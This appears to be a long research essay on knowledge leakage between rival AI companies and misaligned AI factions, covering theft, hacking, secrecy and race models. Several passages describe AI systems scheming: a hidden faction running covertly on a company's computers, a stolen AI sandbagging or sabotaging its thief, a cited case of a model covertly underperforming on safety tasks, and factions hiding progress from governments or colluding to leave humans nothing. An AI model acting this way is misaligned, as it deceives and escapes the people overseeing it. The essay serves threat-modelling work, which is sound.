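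Much of what leaks between companies today leaks through people, who change jobs, talk to friends at rival firms or sell secrets. In his comments on Davidson's 2025 post, Kokotajlo argued that these routes would close once AI had taken over research. Humans would no longer hold the important secrets, and a human spy could not join a company made up of AI systems in a data centre. He also thought a leader could stop its AI systems from leaking far more easily than an industry can stop its employees from leaking. Any remaining human spies would still work at human speed. If research ran 100 times faster than today, a design that took a spy a year to obtain would be out of date by a century of research at today's pace.

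Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he doubted that they had ever accounted for much of the leakage. He suspected that rivals had learned more from OpenAI selling and publicising its reasoning model o1 than from spies, though he wasn't sure. If he is right, an AI company that keeps selling its products will keep leaking knowledge even after it has no human researchers. Kokotajlo expected a leader to keep its best AI for itself and sell only its second-best, so its customers would always be learning from an outdated AI.

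A misaligned faction that hides from humans would not publish or sell anything under its own name, which rules out the leakage route Davidson considered most important. But it would probably run on a company's computers, and employees who copy disks, read logs or change jobs could leak its secrets without knowing that it existed. If the faction's discoveries also improved the company's products, rivals could distill those products too.

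Kokotajlo's argument also assumes that the AI systems are loyal. A rival can't offer an AI a higher salary, but it could offer to run a million copies of that AI. Whether that would tempt the AI depends on what it wants.

### Copies that know only what they need

Several earlier arguments about loyalty and theft concern whole brain emulations, software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that groups of copied minds could be extremely loyal. A group could save one version of a mind, test copies of it in staged situations, inspect its software, and then make as many trusted copies as it needed. Since experience might change a copy's values, the group would delete each copy after a short time and replace it with a fresh one. The copies would accept this if they cared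 more about the group's aims than about their own survival.

Deletion also limits what a copy can leak. Shulman imagined rival groups letting one another's inspectors into their territory to check compliance with a treaty. The inspectors could send only short, public messages and would regularly return to an earlier saved state, which human inspectors can't do. These limits would prevent them from using what they had seen to plan an attack.

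*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an even stricter arrangement, in which two emulations can send copies of themselves into a "safe" that lets out only a single yes or no. One copy tells the other its secret, and the other reports only whether the secret has convinced it. Two AI factions could use something similar to prove a claim or negotiate a deal without revealing any technology.

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* that relying on short-lived copies could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, which may be hard to merge into one mind. A faction that deletes its researchers every evening to protect its secrets loses everything they did not write down, which slows the research that its lead depends on. Hanson also doubted that large groups could keep their values identical, because finding and removing every divergence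 might take a lot of resources.

In today's AI models, deletion would also protect only part of a faction's knowledge, because all copies of a model use the same weights. Suppose a faction has made 1,000 discoveries and gives each copy notes on ten of them. A rival that captures one copy's notes learns 1% of the discoveries. But the faction may want to train its model on all 1,000, because this makes every copy a better researcher. Each copy's weights then contain some trace of every discovery, and the faction can no longer restrict a discovery to the copies that need it. Giving copies only the notes they need therefore best protects the newest discoveries, which the model hasn't been trained on yet.

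### Could a weaker rival copy the leader's designs?

A rival that obtains a design still has to understand it, and how quickly it can do so depends on how good its own AI is, as Kokotajlo and Davidson agreed. To see how much this matters, suppose that copying a product takes 12 months today and that the leader's research has become 100 times faster:

| How much faster the follower copies | Time to copy | What the leader achieves meanwhile, at today's pace |
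|---|---|---|
| No faster | 12 months | 100 years of progress |
| 10 times | 5 weeks | 10 years of progress |
| 50 times | 1 week | 2 years of progress |
| 100 times | 4 days | 1 year of progress |

The follower keeps up as well as it does now only in the last row. In the second row, leakage is ten times faster than today, but the follower is still much worse off.

Kokotajlo used *AI 2027* to guess which row would apply to a follower six months behind. In that story, when the leader's algorithms are improving at 100 times the normal speed, the follower's AI is not yet as good at research as the best humans. He estimated that later in the story, a six-month lag still means a roughly 100-fold difference in research speed. Davidson thought a six-month lead in such a takeoff might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. Both estimates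 rely on a fictional scenario with a very fast takeoff. If the takeoff were slower, or the lag only a few weeks, the follower would be much closer to the last row.

Davidson also pointed out that the follower might not have to rely on its own AI. If two leading companies were competing for customers, a foreign manufacturer could rent AI from one of them and use it to copy other companies' products. A single leader would have good reason to forbid this. A misaligned faction could try the same thing by paying for access to a rival's model, although the rival's best model might not be for sale.

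### Skills that fit in a file

A follower can run a stolen AI without understanding it. Complexity may therefore protect a faction's designs but not the AI systems that produce them.

Human organisations are harder to steal from because much of their knowledge is in people's heads. East Germany stole a huge number of documents, but it could not steal the engineers who knew how to use them. Similarly, Davidson didn't think that even a superintelligent AI could easily steal the knowledge of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, because the company keeps it on offline computers and in people's heads. If AI systems did ASML's research, much of the knowledge now in people's heads would be in a file. A thief that copies a model gets as many workers as it has the chips to run, all with the skills that took the leader years to train, whereas a company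 that hires its rival's best engineer gets only one worker.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, foresaw this danger for emulations, which he called uploads. An upload that lost a single copy to pirates might end up as millions of slaves. He therefore expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid about security. They might prefer physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct when breached, and they might refuse to travel as data without strong encryption. Shulman expected emulations to be more tempting to pirate than any software today, because their labour would be a much larger share of what businesses pay for.

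In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argued that such theft might not be profitable. Competition among copies drives wages down to little more than the cost of the hardware they run on, so an enslaved copy is hardly cheaper than a hired one. This argument works for ordinary jobs, where the thief could hire someone just as good. But the leader doesn't rent out its best AI researcher, so a follower that steals it gets something it could not have bought.

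Hanson also noted that emulations, however loyal to their own group of copies, would need property rights to protect them from theft and enslavement by other groups. A misaligned faction in hiding could not go to court or call the police, so it would have to rely entirely on its own security.

The thief still needs time to copy the model's weights, because faster research doesn't by itself make the network connection faster. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the thief copies them at 10 megabytes a second to avoid being noticed. Copying them takes more than two days. If research is 100 times faster than today, the leader makes nearly eight months of progress at today's pace in that time.

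### AI attackers and AI defenders

Stealing the file would usually require breaking into a network, and AI agents already do some of this work. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported a marked rise since September in attacks by AI agents. The attackers combined security testers' tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agents searched more thoroughly than human attackers, learned immediately from failures, and could find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. But they exploited only familiar kinds of weakness, and good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks that the NCSC had seen (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that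 future tools might be stealthier.

This favours a faction that follows good practice, and AI systems might follow it more consistently than tired employees. But most of the evidence comes from attacks on ordinary organisations. An attacker with plenty of easy targets has little reason to reveal its best methods, and the NCSC can count only the attacks somebody noticed.

A week later, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a less reassuring result. The test network, Zero Energy, imitated the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It had stronger security than an earlier AISI network, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models still broke in without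 human help in every run they completed. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally prevent the models from hacking, but a misaligned faction would presumably do the same.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов* ("Twelve attempts, twelve successes") that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At that price, an attack can be worth trying even if it is very unlikely to succeed. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, an attacker would spend an average of $500,000 before getting in, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. However, the defender might notice the attack within the first few thousand attempts.

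An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt on this network, while the newer model always succeeded. This gives some support to Kokotajlo's view that a leader well ahead in AI would be very hard for its rivals to hack. For knowledge to leak to a follower, the weaker side has to break into the stronger side's network. The leader can attack its own network with its best model and repair the weaknesses it finds before a follower's model is good enough to find them. However, one test is weak evidence, and a follower with many more chips could make up for a weaker model by trying more often.

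Defenders can't always use better AI as quickly as attackers can. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expected AI to help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet reliable enough. An attacker loses little if its agent makes a mistake, but a defender's agent might shut down the network it protects. AI also helps to find and repair flaws, however. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October 2026, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). A faction whose AI writes and checks all its software might not have to wait for human organisations to install such repairs.

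AI can also find flaws in the mathematics that security relies on. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. A faction could use such a scheme to check that an instruction came from one of its own copies. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Experts had missed the flaw in years of review, but finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*.

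The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's published code recovers the key of HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK, in under four hours on one large server.

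No production system was affected, so AI helped the defenders by exposing a flaw before anyone relied on the scheme. The case suggests that a faction can't assume its codes are safe just because its own AI has failed to break them, since a more capable rival might succeed. This is a bigger problem for the follower than for the leader, which can test its codes with better AI than its rivals have. Knowledge may then flow mainly from the follower to the leader, which would increase the lead.

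### Would a stolen AI work for its thief?

A stolen document is equally useful to anyone who can read it, but a stolen misaligned AI has its own goals and may not work as well for the thief as for its owner. The earlier calculations about theft assumed that it would, so they may overstate how much theft closes the gap.

A stolen AI's loyalty would depend on what it wants. If it wants to bring about a certain future that its old faction is working towards, it has a reason to harm the thief. If it mainly wants to keep running, or to get rewards for itself, the thief can offer it those things. These goals also determine whether a rival could bribe an AI to leak secrets without stealing it. Hanson thought that some families of copied minds would be very loyal and that others would fight constantly. Shulman argued that even a mind that cared only about its own future copies would want those copies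 to care about one another, so it would try to make them loyal.

A stolen AI that was disloyal to the thief might refuse to work, but it could do more damage by pretending to cooperate. It could hold back effort, recommend unpromising experiments, hide flaws in the thief's software, or send information back to its old faction. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research tasks. A thief might find this behaviour harder to notice than OpenAI did, because it would know less about how well the model normally works. But OpenAI's finding did not involve a theft or a rival faction, so it is not evidence that a stolen model would stay loyal to anyone.

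Even partial disloyalty could cancel the benefit of a theft. Suppose a stolen AI can do four times as much research per chip as the thief's own AI. If the thief spends half of its chips checking the stolen AI's work, the advantage falls to a factor of two. If the stolen AI also secretly holds back half its effort, the advantage disappears. An AI that was 100 times as productive would still have a 25-fold advantage after the same losses, but it would also be better at deceiving the thief.

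Some tasks are much easier to check than others. If the thief asks for a program that runs twice as fast, it can time the result. If it asks which line of research to pursue for the next year, it may not find out the advice was bad until the year is over. A thief would therefore gain most from giving the stolen AI problems with testable answers. It could also train its own model on the answers that pass, then stop using the stolen AI.

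The thief also controls everything the stolen AI sees, so it could make the AI believe it was still working for its old faction. If the AI became suspicious, the thief could return it to an earlier state and try a different story, as often as it liked. The AI would not remember the previous attempts, so it would have to see through the deception every time.

The old faction could prepare its members for this. Hanson expected emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations they could not distinguish from reality. An emulation in an unusual situation would then suspect a test and behave especially loyally. Similarly, an AI that knew its faction staged fake thefts would have a reason to stay loyal after a real one. But this only helps if the AI notices something unusual, which a careful thief would try to prevent.

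Finally, since the thief has the weights, it could retrain the stolen AI to pursue its own goals, as companies already do with open-weight models. But it would be hard to tell whether the retraining had worked, because an AI that understood what was happening might behave as the thief wanted until it had an opportunity to do otherwise. A misaligned thief would face the same problem that its own developers had failed to solve, with an AI more capable than itself. Retraining the AI heavily as a precaution might also damage the skills the thief had stolen.

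Human organisations have a milder version of this problem. A newly hired engineer may still feel loyal to a former employer, but usually chose to move. An AI faction could gain much more skill at once through theft, but with much less certainty of being able to use it.

### Factions descended from the same model

Rival factions might begin as copies of one model, for instance if different companies or governments ran the same model and groups of copies later developed separate aims. They would start with the same weights, so their only secrets from one another would be what each had learned where it was running. Identical weights contain identical concepts, so Yudkowsky's doubt in the 2008 debate that one AI could use what another had learned would hardly apply.

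Shared ancestry would also make later leaks more useful. Developers distribute small add-on files that give a model new skills, and these generally work only with the model they were made for. A faction could immediately install an add-on stolen from a close relative, whereas an unrelated faction would have to work out how to train the same skill into its own model. A faction might also find close relatives easier to hack, because they would tend to make similar mistakes and hide things in similar places.

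Misaligned AI factions would probably also make many of the same discoveries. If two factions each make 100 discoveries in a month and 80 are the same, each lacks only 20 of the other's, even if nothing leaks. Better security would not prevent this overlap.

However, copies with exactly the same goals for the world would have little reason to compete. Factions that do compete must either have developed different goals or each want something for themselves, such as control of the available chips. If each copy mainly wants to keep itself running, a related faction that stole a copy would know to offer to keep it running, since its own members want the same for themselves.

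The models would become less similar as each faction retrained its own. Add-ons made for one faction's model would stop working on another's, and a faction that trained a new model from scratch might end up with one that had little in common with the others. This would happen sooner if research accelerated. A faction could stay close to the original by returning to a saved version, as Shulman's groups do, but it would have to give up later improvements to the weights.

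### How the factors compare

These factors have no common unit, so nobody can add them up to get a leakage rate. Factions of similar ability would plausibly leak faster than companies do today, because each could copy the other's designs quickly and might be able to steal a whole workforce in one file. If one faction got far ahead, its rivals would have more to gain from theft but would be worse at hacking, understanding designs and controlling a stolen AI. Leakage would then resemble the logistic model, in which a follower can fall too far behind to learn.

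| Factor | Effect on the leakage rate | Does the effect keep pace with accelerating research? |
|---|---|---|
| No human researchers to hire or bribe | Lowers it, if the AI systems are loyal | Yes, because the route stays closed at any speed |
| Remaining human spies and company staff | Raise it | No, people work at the same speed as before |
| Hidden factions don't publish or sell | Lowers it | Yes, for as long as they stay hidden |
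| Copies that know only what they need | Lowers it, mainly for new discoveries | Yes, but deleting copies slows research |
| Designs too complex for a weaker rival | Lowers it | Yes, and it gets stronger as the capability gap grows |
| AI that copies from clues | Raises it | Only if the follower's AI is nearly as good as the leader's |
| Skills stored in a file | Raises it | Mostly, though moving the file still takes time |
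| Automated hacking | Raises it between equals | Only if the follower's attacks improve as fast as the leader's defences |
| No courts or police | Raises it | Yes, the lack of protection doesn't depend on speed |
| Stolen AI that works against its thief | Lowers it | Uncertain, because better AI could help with both deception and detection |
| Descent from the same model | Raises it at first | No, it fades faster as factions retrain more often |

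## Who could change the leakage rate on purpose, and at what cost?

Players can deliberately change several of the factors that set the leakage rate. A leader can refuse to sell its best AI, followers can share what they know or spend more on spying, and humans facing several misaligned factions could pass one faction's secrets to another. Each of these choices has a downside, and the other players will respond to it.

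### What hoarding costs a leader

If American AI companies compete for foreign customers, as Davidson expected, the government would have to block those sales to protect the country's AI lead. That would reduce American output, and the customers might go to Chinese suppliers instead. Even then, he thought it unrealistic to stop a rival country from obtaining a single chip or robot to take apart.

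The companies' interests differ from the country's because each seller keeps all its revenue but bears only part of the damage. Suppose a sale earns one company $1 billion but leaks technology that costs five American companies, including the seller, $3 billion in future business, split equally. The seller loses only $0.6 billion of that, so it makes the sale. A company with no domestic rivals would bear the whole $3 billion and refuse. This fits Davidson's view that a single company would find it easier than a country to make only the trades that preserve its lead.

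Davidson thought the United States was not coordinated enough to hoard its technology, and that many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies and making everyone poorer, themselves included. A small group that seized power in a coup might hoard it, since obedient AI could run the government and much of the economy for the group. But he thought it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

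Secrecy can also slow the leader's own research. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, noted that AI researchers prefer employers that let them publish. This probably matters most to talented young researchers, who gain the most from showing what they can do. A secretive project also gets less help from outsiders and can't easily compare its work with theirs. In the extreme case, it has to make every discovery and build every component itself.

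Whether secrecy widens a lead depends on how much leakage it prevents and how much it slows the leader. In the earlier example of a resting gap, halving the leakage rate raised the lead from 60 points to 120 for a leader moving at 8 points a month. If the secrecy also slows the leader to 6 points a month, the gap settles at 80, and at 5 points a month it settles at 60 again. This secrecy would therefore shrink the lead if it slowed the leader by more than three eighths.

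Some discoveries aren't worth hiding. Bostrom gave the example of a mining company that finds a way to reach ore in its own difficult deposits. It can profit from the technique even if every other mining company copies it. An AI developer that owned most of the world's chips would likewise lose little by publishing a method that works only at a huge scale. A developer also gives up less of its lead by publishing early than by publishing late, because much of what it reveals years before the decisive stage would have spread by then anyway. A project could start open and become secretive later, but its rivals would then have no reason to treat its openness as a promise to share the benefits of AI.

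### Would an AI faction hoard more?

A hidden faction has no customers to lose and no researchers who want to publish. If its members share goals, none of them will sell its secrets for private gain, so it avoids the five companies' problem. And if it expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage, lost revenue matters only if the money would have bought something it needs to win.

But a faction needs chips and electricity, and people to build and maintain data centres until robots can. One that secretly runs on a company's computers gets all this free for as long as the company can pay for it. It therefore benefits when the company's products sell well, even though rivals can learn from those products. A faction that operates openly would have to trade for what it needs, since most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would be outside its control.

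Such a faction could choose trades that reveal little. A rival can take apart a robot the faction sells, but would learn much less from the faction's profits on financial markets. Bostrom mentioned that an inventor can make money just by knowing before others that an important technology has become feasible. The faction could also rent out AI systems that refuse to help customers copy new technology, a possibility Davidson raised for American companies.

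How much knowledge a faction can hold back depends on its competition. If several factions need chips from the same manufacturer, the manufacturer can demand their designs as part of the price, and a faction that refuses may lose the chips to one that agrees. Trade could then spread knowledge even between factions that don't care about money.

### Hiding methods and hiding progress

A leader can slow leakage by hiding its methods. It can also, or instead, hide its progress, which leaves rivals unsure how far behind they are and affects how hard they work and what risks they take. Bostrom thought that openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare for advanced AI but might also intensify the race.

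Rivals sometimes respond to mere news of progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of someone else's breakthrough.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how knowledge of rivals' capabilities affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams. Choosing less safety makes a team more likely to win, but also makes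 its AI more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1, capability between 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity of 0.5, capability between 0 and 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The first column is the safest, but a leader can't achieve it through secrecy, because each team would still know its own capability. The other two columns show the effect of hiding progress from a rival. Secrecy lowers the risk from 42% to 33% when enmity is high and capabilities vary widely. When enmity is lower and capability matters less than risk-taking, secrecy raises the risk from 67% to 78%, because a team that can see it has a comfortable lead takes more precautions than one that has to guess.

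Leakage can also reduce safety in this model. When all capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead accepts a 20% risk of disaster. If leakage halves its lead to 0.4, it accepts a 60% risk. Bostrom similarly argued that if making an AI safe took six months after the rest of it was finished, a leader in a close race might have to skip that work or lose its lead.

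A leader that advertises its lead may discourage some rivals and make others more reckless. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that states compete less if they discover that they are far apart in capability, but that revealing capabilities can also increase the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

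Hiding progress can also let a leader pull ahead before anyone reacts. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that could agree to develop AI only as fast as safety research advances. Each firm sees the other's models only when they are deployed, after a delay of L months. If the safe pace is a fraction g of full speed, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of L × (1 − g) months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. With a six-month delay and a safe pace of half speed, the lead is three months.

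The rival can then race too, but it never catches up, because both firms have the same top speed and the model includes no leakage. If 10% of the gap leaked each month, the lead would halve in about seven months, provided the rival could learn from the leader's unreleased AI models.

A longer delay makes cheating more attractive. If the danger of going too fast is very low, the firms race however short the delay is. If the danger is moderate, they can keep to the safe pace only when the delay is short enough, and if it is high enough, they can do so whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example through evaluators such as METR. An evaluator can report how capable a model is without explaining how it works, although Anthropic's redactions of METR's report suggest that developers don't always find the two easy to separate.

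A misaligned faction would have another reason to hide its progress. Bostrom expected that openness about capabilities would help governments see when and where to take control of an AI project. Governments might overlook a faction that looked weak until they could no longer stop it.

Developers sometimes reveal their progress in order to warn others. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but rivals also learned from it what Anthropic could build. In Ding's model, a rival may speed up after such a warning, and the most advanced labs have the most to lose if it does, so they withhold warnings more often. Labs warn more often when they are rewarded for it, but the reward can also make the rival more likely to speed up after each warning. A confidential channel for warnings can make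 that response less likely.

### What followers can do

Followers that pool their knowledge can keep up with a leader that none of them could match alone, as long as they discover different things. Suppose the leader makes 100 discoveries a month and three followers make 60 each. With no overlap, the followers have 180 between them. If all three make the same 40 discoveries and each makes 20 of its own, they have 100 and only keep pace. Factions descended from the same model would probably overlap a lot, so they would gain less from pooling.

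A pool also has to stay together. Davidson imagined 100 equal parties, of which 51 form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. A follower that expects its partners to drop it later has a reason to keep its best discoveries to itself now. Davidson thought a shared ideology might hold such a bloc together, or AI might let its members make commitments they couldn't break.

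A follower can also bargain with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. The pact can last without outside enforcement. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large.

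Spying is most worthwhile when there is a lot to steal. Suppose a follower can spend its budget on either 1 extra point of research a month or 2 extra percentage points on the monthly leakage rate. Spying is the better choice only if the gap is above 50 points and the follower can use what it steals.

A follower that relies on spying may also be unable to keep any lead it gains. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly continues and overtakes it. Once ahead, the follower has only its own slow research, so the leader still completes the takeoff first, less than four months after it resumes work.

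Catching up may also provoke the leader into sabotage, so followers that are about to catch up have good reason to hide their progress too. Davidson suggested that a leading company could protect its position by launching cyberattacks on its rivals' development or by buying most of the world's AI chips. These measures mainly slow the follower's own research, whereas better security reduces leakage. In Gan's constant-speed model, if the raw lead is 6 months and the follower's catch-up time is 12 months, a 10% cut in either the follower's own research or leakage adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. Sabotage would be more effective than secrecy against a follower that depends less on leakage.

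The threat of sabotage could also restrain a leader. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals for the United States and China to sustain cooperation on AI by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. A weaker faction could make a similar threat only if it could reach the leader's hardware, perhaps with human help.

### Should humans pass secrets to weaker factions?

Whether leakage is good for humans depends on who is ahead. Gan considered a leading country that pauses to do safety research for as long as it can without losing its lead. Halving the leakage rate extends the longest possible pause from 12 months to 15.2 and lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 29% to 18%. If the leader still pauses for only 12 months, the probability falls only to 25%, so most of the benefit comes from the longer pause.

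Gan did not include the cost of reducing leakage. He also assumed that the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff. If the follower's AI stays dangerous after that, the probability of a catastrophe with the original 12-month pause is 94% instead of 29%.

A misaligned leader would not use a longer lead to protect humans, so that is no longer a reason to reduce leakage. Humans might instead want to increase leakage by giving the leader's methods to weaker factions or forcing every faction to disclose its research. The main purpose would be to prevent any faction from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If several factions are about equally capable, each has a reason to stop the others from taking over.

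Bostrom described the most hopeful version of this idea, in which many AI systems pursue different goals, none can seize control alone or in a coalition, and they compete to offer humans good deals, as companies compete for customers. But he questioned how long this balance would last without a state powerful enough to regulate the systems.

Spreading methods could also shift the competition towards chips. Bostrom argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. Governments can control chips more easily than ideas, so humans might keep more influence over which faction leads. This would work less well if factions already had plenty of chips and needed only one more insight for a large jump in ability. Any faction, even a small one that would never have got so far alone, could then make the jump by adding that insight to the shared knowledge.

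But a balance between AI systems might not protect humans. Bostrom noted that competition among modern humans did little to help the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. He also compared humans in a world of many powerful AI systems to the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which hoped to survive by allying with a strong state. If the systems use the same published methods, they may also all have the same flaws.

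Helping weaker factions also increases the number of factions that could cause a catastrophe. If each faction with a certain technology has an independent 5% chance of causing one each year, the annual risk is 5% with one such faction and 19% with four. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the probability of disaster from 42% to 67% when capabilities are public and enmity is at the higher level in the table above.

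A weak faction might leave a dangerous technology alone until somebody helps it catch up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a follower with limited capabilities doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The same is true if the rivals are only moderately hostile. Their model is about states, so a desperate AI faction might behave differently.

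Factions could also make a deal with each other that harms humans. Suppose two factions are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources they both want. Fighting would give each an average of 40% of the resources, so both would prefer to split everything evenly and leave humans with nothing. Making the weaker faction stronger could make such a split more likely, because the leader would no longer be confident of winning. Bostrom also thought that advanced AI systems might have better ways of coordinating than humans do.

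Humans who passed the leading faction's methods to a weaker one might not understand them well enough to tell whether they would slightly narrow the gap or put the weaker faction far ahead. A leader that expected humans to steal its methods could plant flawed ones, or code that made the recipient easier to hack. Similarly, a faction forced to disclose its work could publish outdated work and keep the rest secret. Another faction might be able to spot this, but it would have its own reasons to lie.

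Sharing safety techniques is less risky when the recipient wants to use them to protect humans. Bostrom thought sharing them was clearly good if it didn't reveal too much else. In Gan's model, if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the probability of a catastrophe falls from 94% to 47%. But a misaligned faction could use the same techniques to keep its new AI systems loyal to its goals, which would not make the faction any safer for humans.

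*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. Humans dealing with rival factions would have to make a similar decision with less information and probably less time than developers do now. If they still controlled a faction's chips, they could cut off access later, but they could not take back a method the faction had already learned.
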